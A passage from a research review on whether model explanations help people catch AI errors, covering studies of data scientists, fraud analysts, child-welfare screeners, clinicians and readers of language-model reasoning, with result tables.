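Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better, with an effect size of 0.30. That second estimate rests on 24 results and is uncertain enough to include no benefit, and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

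A plausible reason for this pattern is that feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers, whereas without it they can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing. But feedback isn't sufficient. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every case and still found no benefit from explanations. Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A fraud analyst may wait weeks to learn that an approved purchase was fraudulent, and may never learn that a declined one was legitimate.

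## Observations of data scientists using explanation tools

Data scientists build and test models, so they should find explanations easier to read than do the online volunteers in most experiments. They also work at an earlier stage than reviewers, and may decide whether a model is ready for use and which explanation the reviewers will see. A fault that a data scientist misses can therefore affect every case a reviewer later checks.

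Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists use two popular explanation tools to look for problems in a model, then surveyed 197 more people.

### Six problems in the income data

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. The researchers then built examples of those problems into data from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven participants each received the data, a model, a printed tutorial and a set of charts. Six worked with a GAM, and five with SHAP charts of a black-box model made of decision trees. After exploring freely, the participants answered ten questions, six of which gave them a chance to notice a problem.

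| Problem | How it appeared | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | The model had learned from 1994 incomes | 10 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns recorded the same facts about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30 to 60 | 3 |
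| Duplicate labels | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 problems each, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The two problems they noticed most often were ones a data scientist could recognise largely from experience. They noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

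The false ages are the clearest example. Data scientists often fill a gap in a column with the column's average, which for age was 38. Because the researchers did this only for high earners, the model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn well, and its predictions jumped at that age. One GAM user saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same false ages the model had learned from, so it couldn't expose them.

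The GAM user read the curve correctly, since the model did favour people aged 38, but mistook an accurate description of the model for evidence that the model was right. Interpretability makes this kind of fault in a model visible, but someone still has to ask why people aged 38 should earn more than those aged 37 or 39.

Two of the eleven instead used the tools too little. One lost faith in SHAP after struggling to understand how it calculated the scores. This person also noticed that the charts used different scales, and asked whether reading them required "some sort of calipers". Many of the others missed this difference and misjudged how much each input had contributed.

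Everyone had one of the tools, so this part of the study can't show whether the charts made people miss more than they would have without them.

### The survey and the scrambled charts

The survey used the same data, models and charts. The 197 participants, all with some experience of machine learning, could see the results of common commands but couldn't run their own. They took about 44 minutes on average.

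People who used the GAM correctly answered more questions about the charts, such as which input was the third most important, than people who used SHAP. They were also more confident that they understood the charts and reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX. This fits Rudin's preference for interpretable models. However, the two tools explained different models, because calculating SHAP scores for the GAM would have taken too long. The models were about equally accurate (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the black box), but the black box may have behaved in more complicated ways, and the two tools also drew their charts differently. The workload scores also cannot show whether either tool added effort, because there was again no group without a tool.

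About half of the participants unknowingly saw charts with scrambled labels. The researchers had rearranged the names so that the least important inputs appeared most important, and vice versa. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM. But they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable, and few people in any group wrote that they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. The scrambling also did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use. Across the survey, about two thirds rated its readiness above the middle of the scale.

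One participant who was given scrambled SHAP charts wrote that a high income "makes actual sense" for a white, married graduate with a full-time job in the private sector. That fits American incomes in 1994, but it would have sounded just as believable whatever the chart showed. People who judge an explanation by whether it fits a familiar story can easily fail to notice that a chart has the wrong labels. The fall in confidence suggests that some participants sensed a problem but didn't write it down or didn't think it serious enough to delay the model.

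Kaur and colleagues also asked what the score axis on each chart stood for. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% of people described it accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or people's actual incomes. This is a demanding test, because someone may compare two bars correctly without being able to define the units. The researchers acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

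### Settling for a good enough answer

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that tested *bounded rationality* as a possible reason for these mistakes. This theory holds that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity, so they often *satisfice*, or choose the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. A clear chart may encourage this by making people feel that they already have the answer.

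The researchers divided 119 practitioners among five set-ups and asked them all the same five questions about the income data, which again contained the false ages. One group had a model but no ready-made charts, so its members had to write code or open hints. Two groups saw GAM or SHAP charts. The other two had interactive tools that also let them change a person's details and compare cases.

| Set-up | Correct answers | NASA-TLX effort (1 to 7) | Time on the questions |
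|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 59% | 4.2 | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.3 | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 3.5 | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 41% | 4.5 | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 42% | 4.7 | 4.6 minutes |

All four groups with explanation tools did significantly worse than the group without ready-made charts. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone guessing would have scored 40%, about the same as the people with tools. But they weren't choosing at random, since many picked an answer that looked right on the chart. In one question, participants saw a person's scores and had to work out the model's prediction. One tempting answer was that the model predicted a low income because its baseline was strongly negative, but the other scores outweighed the baseline.

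The ordinary charts reduced both effort and accuracy. The interactive tools took about as much effort as working without charts, but people still did badly. One participant found the tool a burden and complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Kaur and colleagues think people took shortcuts with the ordinary charts because the answers seemed obvious, and with the interactive tools because exploring them was tiring. This is a reason not to give fraud analysts a full dashboard, but it is weaker evidence against a single what-if button.

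People in the group without ready-made charts still had explanations. They used three of the five hints on average, and the hints pointed them to ways of producing explanations. For the question about one person's scores, the hint contained the same kind of chart the other groups saw. The experiment therefore mainly compares doing an analysis with receiving a finished one. Writing code probably made people examine the data more closely, but it took them four to six times as long.

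### Expertise in machine learning

Experience seems to help people read explanations, but there is less evidence that it makes them question what they read. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately. They were also less confident in the model and less willing to deploy it, although the links with confidence were weak. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags".

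In the 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not measurably affect whether people satisficed. People with more hours using explanation tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart.

Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy either. In the survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, but in the later experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to get fewer right. This may be because the survey asked people to find information in a chart, while the experiment included wrong answers that could seem right after a quick look at the chart.

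*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Each participant thought aloud while using SHAP charts to explore a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

Naqvi and colleagues attribute the experts' worse results to how the two groups worked. The novices inspected every chart, memorised details and often went back to the charts before answering. The experts tended to study one chart of each kind, skim the rest and rely on hypotheses they had already formed about the data. Novices also spent a larger share of the session on the tutorial (12% against 9%). But both groups spent about a third of their time on the SHAP charts, so time spent on the charts doesn't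 explain the difference in results.

The gap is less than one question out of ten, and in groups this small it could easily be due to chance. The scores are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 points in the experts' favour to about 21 points in the novices'.

The study also did not clearly separate experts from novices. The researchers set 67% on a test of AI knowledge as the threshold for experts, then reclassified some participants after interviewing them. Seven of the eleven novices had scored above the threshold, and one expert had scored 45%. The study is poor evidence about how veteran data scientists read explanations, because nobody was over 30 and two of the experts had only five months of job experience.

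The questions mostly tested careful reading of the charts, and the researchers hadn't planted any faults, so the scores don't show which group would be better at finding faults. Participants' spoken comments suggest that each group had its own weakness. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth. One misremembered a chart as showing that men on the Titanic were more likely to survive, and then decided that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. Women survived far more often, as another novice correctly read from the charts.

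Experts checked SHAP against their own code and knowledge, but several blamed it for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts could help them find such problems. Experts also had trouble reading the scores, which are not slopes. After the tutorial, one was still unsure whether a score of −0.86 was a slope.

Experts preferred dense charts that let them compare several inputs, and one called the bar charts "too simplistic". Novices preferred the bar charts and found the dense ones "cluttered", although they read the dense charts more accurately as the session went on. This is roughly what cognitive load theory would predict. An organisation might need to offer new and experienced staff different views of the same explanation.

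### Teaching people to use a tool

A longer tutorial may help people use an unfamiliar explanation, even if they don't master all the ideas behind it. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, gave ten practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes on a tool they had designed. The tool used *weight of evidence*, a measure of how much a fact changes the odds of one answer against another. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is the logarithm of 2. The logarithm of the final odds is the logarithm of the starting odds plus the weights of all the facts.

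The participants used the tool to examine a model that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle. The tool could explain a prediction in stages, first showing why the model had ruled out some categories and then comparing the rest. It could also group the model's 59 inputs so that people didn't have to read every score at once.

Seven of the ten participants correctly answered questions about why the model had ruled out particular categories. One said that without the stages they "wouldn't have thought twice" about a group of inputs that separated two of the categories. Seven participants struggled with the starting odds in the tutorial, and most of them eventually ignored the odds or used them incorrectly. They still managed to answer later questions in which the starting odds mattered, perhaps by using the probabilities on the screen. Some participants confused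 a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, even if they had less experience. But they chose how long to spend, so diligence may explain both the longer time and the better answers. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and they had no comparison group with a different tool or no tutorial. Training is still worth testing on reviewers, because it is much easier for an employer to provide 40 minutes of training once than extra time for every case.

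Participants most often asked for more interactive controls. In the 2024 experiment, people with interactive tools reported more effort and were no more accurate, so adding what users ask for may not improve their decisions.

### Trusting a tool because other people use it

Listening to participants as they worked also showed researchers why those participants trusted a tool, which a test score wouldn't have revealed. One participant in the 2020 study reasoned that SHAP was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but noted that SHAP was "a pretty popular tool" and assumed there was a reason for showing the values. Most experiments use an unnamed explanation made for the study, so a tool's reputation can't influence participants.

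A few remarks can't show how common this kind of trust is, or whether it makes people less careful. To find out, researchers could show two groups the same charts, telling one group that the tool is well known and the other that it is new. Thinking aloud may also lead people to notice more than they otherwise would, or to invent reasons that didn't influence them.

Observation can also expose bad data that might go unnoticed in an online survey. Naqvi and colleagues abandoned their first round of recruitment, in which 400 people had scored highly on the online test of AI knowledge. Most of the people they interviewed knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions.

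*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, most of them data scientists, from 20 companies. Many used explanations both to check a model themselves and to persuade managers, legal teams or customers that it deserved their trust. A few implied that just having an explanation could reassure people, as a sign of "due diligence". One warned that when enough colleagues are enthusiastic about AI, others find it hard to disagree and the organisation builds "layered assumptions on top of assumptions".

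The practitioners had some criticisms of the methods. A data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile" because it gave very different results from run to run. The same person found SHAP more consistent, but added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." A consultant reported that the most important inputs were usually obvious, and that something new tended to appear at the fifth or sixth. A panel that showed only the top three would leave those out.

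Several interviewees found it useful to discuss a model with people who knew the subject. One said these discussions sometimes revealed that an input was "not properly coded". A colleague who knows about incomes might likewise ask why 38-year-olds do so well, a question that most of the eleven data scientists working alone never raised. But Hong and colleagues interviewed people about their work and didn't watch them do it. They also found participants through their own contacts and looked for people who had experience explaining models, so the interviews don't show how often such conversations happen or how many faults they reveal.

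A more recent survey suggests that popularity still matters. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. When asked why they had chosen their explanation method, with more than one reason allowed, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47% cited its popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

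Most respondents said that explanations had helped, 44% significantly and 32% moderately. The survey was small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer it. Even so, 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not tested whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Organisations therefore shouldn't assume that whoever installed a reviewer's explanation panel has checked that it matches the model.

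## Studies of fraud analysts, child-welfare screeners and clinicians

In several studies, professionals decided about equally well whether an AI system gave its answer alone or with an explanation. They know their subject much better than the volunteers in most experiments, so they might have been expected to get more out of an explanation. The largest gain came from highlighting that showed factory workers where to look for a defect. Many other studies measured whether professionals liked or accepted the advice, which doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

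### Fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review 1,300 real purchases from the online retailer. The analysts first saw the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and a panel of six inputs. The panels came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method that works only on models built from decision trees. For the 2022 follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts 500 purchases for each version of the screen and added two fake panels. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

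| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 60 seconds | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 seconds | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 seconds | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 seconds | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
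| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 seconds | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The 2021 and 2022 studies differ mainly in how the score affected the analysts' accuracy. In 2021, the score seemed to make them less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made them more accurate and the explanations added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 improvement from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, found no significant difference between any of the explanations and the score alone.

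The mix of cases is one likely reason. Half of the purchases in the 2021 study were fraudulent, compared with the true rate of about 15% in 2022. Analysts who expect fraud in about one purchase in seven will approve too many when the rate is one in two, and in 2021 they caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud. The 2021 study also didn't let them escalate doubtful purchases, which they can do at work.

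The follow-up also accounted for the cost of each mistake. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its value, while rejecting a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value, a figure that included the chance of losing the customer. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but lost the most revenue with it, although the difference from the score alone wasn't significant.

The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three real explanations. Each version of the screen had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so the drop amounts to seven or eight more missed cases. None of the explanation methods made a statistically significant difference, but with three analysts and so few frauds, the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

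The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts down is stronger. The increases in time for SHAP and TreeInterpreter were statistically significant. Excluding the ten-minute penalty for escalated purchases, the analysts took about 38 seconds per purchase with the score alone and 48 with SHAP, or about 95 and 75 purchases an hour.

The fake panels also slowed the analysts down, but their decisions were about as good as with real panels. The analysts could tell that something was wrong, because they rated the information much lower and felt less confident, but they didn't escalate more purchases. This suggests that the panels had little influence on their decisions, whether the content was good or bad. However, all three analysts saw the screens in the same order, so they may have learned to ignore the panels by the time the fake ones appeared.

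In interviews, the analysts said the real explanations had helped them find relevant parts of a transaction. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to their organisation's past decisions.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied a simplified version of the same job. Participants saw only cases that a model had flagged and decided whether each alert was correct. They were students and researchers, not professionals, so the study is mainly useful for checking the fraud results with a larger group.

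In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly identified people with high incomes. They were right 59% of the time with the model's confidence score and 61% after they also saw SHAP values. They rated their mental effort at 4.7 without SHAP and 4.8 with it on a nine-point scale. The sample was large enough for Weerts and colleagues to rule out a difference of five percentage points in accuracy or half a point in effort. The students had only five facts to consider, so there may have been little for SHAP to simplify.

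The second experiment used 13 facts about school pupils and had 57 participants, mostly graduate students. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but it changed what people considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of 29 with it.

### What confused child-welfare screeners

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to an American child-welfare agency, screeners decide whether to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help screeners decide. The model uses 461 inputs to score each case from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Screeners discuss cases in teams and spend five to ten minutes on each.

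The teams first tried the score on past cases without an explanation. They often ignored it when they disagreed with it, and one team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means" to use it properly. The researchers then built a screen that showed SHAP values as red bars for inputs that raised the predicted risk and blue bars for inputs that lowered it.

The bars confused people even though the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, one of the simplest kinds of model to explain. One participant saw a long blue bar because both parents' birth dates were missing, "which I can't imagine is protective". The bar could have matched the model's calculation exactly and still made no sense as a fact about a family. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models, because a person needs to understand the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

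Other problems came from how the data described each child. The model recorded age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so a band could have a long bar while the number had almost none. Participants also found it hard to interpret lines such as "child has siblings" followed by "false". Screeners could have taken a "positive" contribution to be a good sign when it actually raised the risk score, so the researchers used "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead.

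One participant complained that the list was too long and wanted to see only the inputs that mattered. The revised screen shows ten inputs unless the user asks for more. It also combines the overlapping age inputs into one, adds up their scores, and displays "child does not have siblings". These changes came after the user study, so no one has tested how much they helped. They take little work, though, and none requires a new explanation method.

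In the user study, 13 screeners reviewed a total of 73 cases, which combined real descriptions of suspected abuse with artificial data. They found the bars helpful in 92% of cases and a what-if tool helpful in only 16%. Screeners had also warned that people might treat the what-if answers as advice on how to make a child safer, although the model does not identify causes. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the what-if tool is useful only when a screener already has a specific question, and that screeners may not have time for more than one display.

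When the screeners thought the model had made a mistake, they tended to disregard the score completely. They didn't use the bars to work out which part of the score was wrong and correct for it. Their most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own judgement.

A separate group of 12 data and social scientists, who had never done this work, said they used the model heavily in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and so would "completely defer to the model". Experiments with lay participants may therefore exaggerate how much experienced reviewers rely on a model. The study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions with the bars, because the artificial data had no real outcomes to compare the decisions with.

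### Overriding faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how screeners respond to wrong scores at work. The county introduced a similar 1-to-20 score in August 2016. For some time afterwards, the software misread some facts about families as zero, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low, usually by a small amount. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

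The score influenced the screeners. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the cases that the model rated high-risk. They didn't always follow the score, though. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After these investigations, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

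Screeners were less successful at correcting the score when it was too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Screeners sent 66% of all marked cases for investigation, and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake.

The results don't prove that the screeners noticed the errors. They had the details of the call and the family's full records, so they may have recognised a dangerous case without thinking about the score. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained afterwards would do as well.

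The county's tool showed only a number, with no explanation or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or misled screeners. If a panel had listed no previous referrals for a family that had several, a screener who knew the history might have spotted the fault. But the panel might also have looked like a reliable summary, and screeners might then have stopped opening the records that contained the correct information. An agency that adds an explanation should therefore keep the original records easy to reach.

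### Clinicians and a biased model

The FDA, the American drug regulator, has called for medical AI to show its logic so that clinicians can check it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing the logic protects patients when the model is biased. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

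The clinicians read short written cases with test results and a chest X-ray. They first diagnosed two patients without AI help, then saw an ordinary model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. Half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced each prediction. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the map had a reason to reject the advice.

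| AI help | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which wasn't statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a three-point drop in accuracy to a seven-point gain, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Even with a seven-point gain, clinicians would still have done worse with the biased model than with no AI.

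The accuracy figures don't show why the maps failed. Some clinicians may not have understood them, and others may have seen that the model was relying on the wrong area but thought its diagnosis could still be right. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

Small gains from explanations are also hard to find when the model works normally. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI system's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of its included studies as having a low risk of bias.

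The type of explanation can affect how readily physicians agree with AI advice. In another experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated advice. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians shown the box gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those shown the typical X-ray did so 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, not a significant difference.

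Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when they saw the box than when they saw the typical example, and agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The box may have helped mainly because it was more convincing. The experiment had no group with advice alone, so it's unclear whether either explanation was better than none. Still, the typical example took longer and helped less, which is a reason to test the argument that prototypes are easier to use than highlighting.

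### Where explanations helped professionals

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. It reports two experiments, one in which electronics factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects, and one in which radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Some participants saw only the AI system's answer, and others also saw a heat map. Participants in both experiments performed better with the heat map, and the factory workers' median error rate was a fifth of the rate without it.

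Unlike many favourable studies, this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The result fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. A worker can look at the highlighted part of a product to see whether it has a defect, but a clinician who sees a highlighted lung still has to combine it with the patient's history and blood tests to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure. However, the overall error rate doesn't measure how often the workers or radiologists caught the AI system's mistakes.

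The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, who improved slightly with explanations, could also compare them directly with the picture.

Other favourable results are harder to apply to reviewers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI system gave correct advice, so participants could have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a different problem with an earlier study, in which five anaesthesiologists used a model with SHAP explanations to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthesiologists did better with this system than alone, but the study didn't test them with the predictions and no explanations, so the benefit could have come entirely from the predictions.

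### Acceptance and satisfaction

Professionals often prefer explanations in the language of their field to charts of scores. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who decide whether to order blood products before an operation. They made a decision, saw the AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. They accepted the advice more when it came with both a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation than with the chart alone or no explanation.

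The extra text didn't make the system seem harder to use. On a five-point scale, the clinicians' agreement that it was unnecessarily complex averaged 1.97 with the result alone, 1.97 with SHAP, and 1.94 with SHAP and the clinical explanation. Their agreement that they would like to use it frequently averaged 2.97, 3.63 and 4.08 in the same three conditions. This is evidence that more material doesn't always feel like more work.

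Accepting advice helps only if the advice is good, so a hospital choosing between these formats would need to know how often clinicians rejected wrong advice with each one.

Interviews also show that people can like a chart without being able to check a model with it. Most of the cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, and several said the bars and colours gave a quick overview. One clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A short explanation cleared up confusion about the axes and units, which supports brief training. Participants also suggested adding normal ranges for test results so they could see whether a value was unusual.

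Another clinician liked that the chart gave most importance to a blood marker of heart strain, because it "matches what I would have guessed". Like the child-welfare screeners, this clinician trusted an explanation that agreed with what they already knew. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a real but very weak link between dermatologists' trust in the system and how much they shared its reasoning (a correlation of 0.09), so shared reasoning explains little of that trust.

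*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds of explanation for an AI system that assessed how far a cancer had spread. Radiologists trusted the most detailed one most because it followed clinical reasoning, but it also increased their cognitive load. A simpler explanation let them check individual lesions but didn't show how the system had combined them into a stage. The extra load might be worthwhile if the system makes its mistakes in that step.

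The fraud studies show that analysts' preferences can be an unreliable guide to which explanations help them. In 2021, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter highest, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They liked LIME least, perhaps because one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations. A year later, the same three analysts were most confident with LIME. They said they were sure of their decision for 36% of purchases with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

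HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study that compared skin diagnoses made using a prediction with its confidence, similar images, heat maps or plain-language explanations from a language model. The researchers reported that explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently, so a company that tests its explanations on members of the public could choose the wrong format for its professional users.

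### Caseload, fatigue and daily use

Written cases let researchers give many clinicians the same patient and the same wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients, but they leave out much of the job. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that a clinician normally sees the patient and can notice a change in the skin or an unusual response. These observations might help a clinician reject bad advice that looks plausible on paper. The study also found that some participants rushed, and suggests that understanding a model takes more time than many health workers gave it.

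Short trials also can't show what happens over a long shift. Jabbour and colleagues' participants saw AI advice for only six patients, and half of the predictions came from a biased model. Serious errors should be much rarer in a hospital, so a clinician might go weeks without seeing one and stop checking the heat map. Repeated use could instead help if the clinician learned which highlighted areas usually indicated an error.

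The fraud analysts made many more decisions, about 1,170 each in the 2022 study, and said they had worked as they would for a client. But the researchers compared average times for each screen, not performance early and late in a shift. A tired analyst might benefit from a panel that points to the right part of a long record, or might skip it because the queue is too long to spend ten seconds reading it.

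The Allegheny County evidence covers about 17 months of real work, but the tool used there gave no explanations. The studies with explanations used past purchases, written cases or artificial data. An organisation that already has an explanation panel could test its effect in real work by hiding the panel for a random half of cases and comparing the decisions, the time taken and the later outcomes. A fraud team could do this with little risk, since the analysts in the 2022 study did no worse without the panel.

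## Reviewing long written reasoning from language models

People who check a language model's output usually read text rather than a chart. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be very long. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on maths questions. A model working as an *agent*, such as one that searches websites and fills in forms for someone, also leaves a log of its actions. According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), checking a long task can mean finding details scattered across hundreds of screenshots and log entries. Researchers can also draw diagrams of the computation inside a model.

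The bars on a fraud panel all show the same kind of score, but written reasoning is a series of claims, and a reviewer has to check whether each one is true, whether it follows from the others and whether anything is missing. With an agent's log, the reviewer also has to check whether the agent did what it reported. Text is easier to start reading than a SHAP chart because it has no axes or units to learn, but fluent writing can make a wrong answer sound well supported.

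Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached the answer, in some cases because the text was set out in steps.

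### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A longer explanation can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence.

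People's confidence rose with the length of the explanation. The measure of their judgement was how often they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 57% with the bare statement and 54% with the long explanation, so the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. Another group, who read the models' ordinary explanations, scored only 59% to 60%. The models therefore contained information about their own reliability that was missing from the explanations. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, people's judgement improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful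 answer with a better one. Bansal and colleagues had found the same problem with law-school questions.

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links to sources separately. In their study, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional language model that was right half the time.

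| What came with the model's answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

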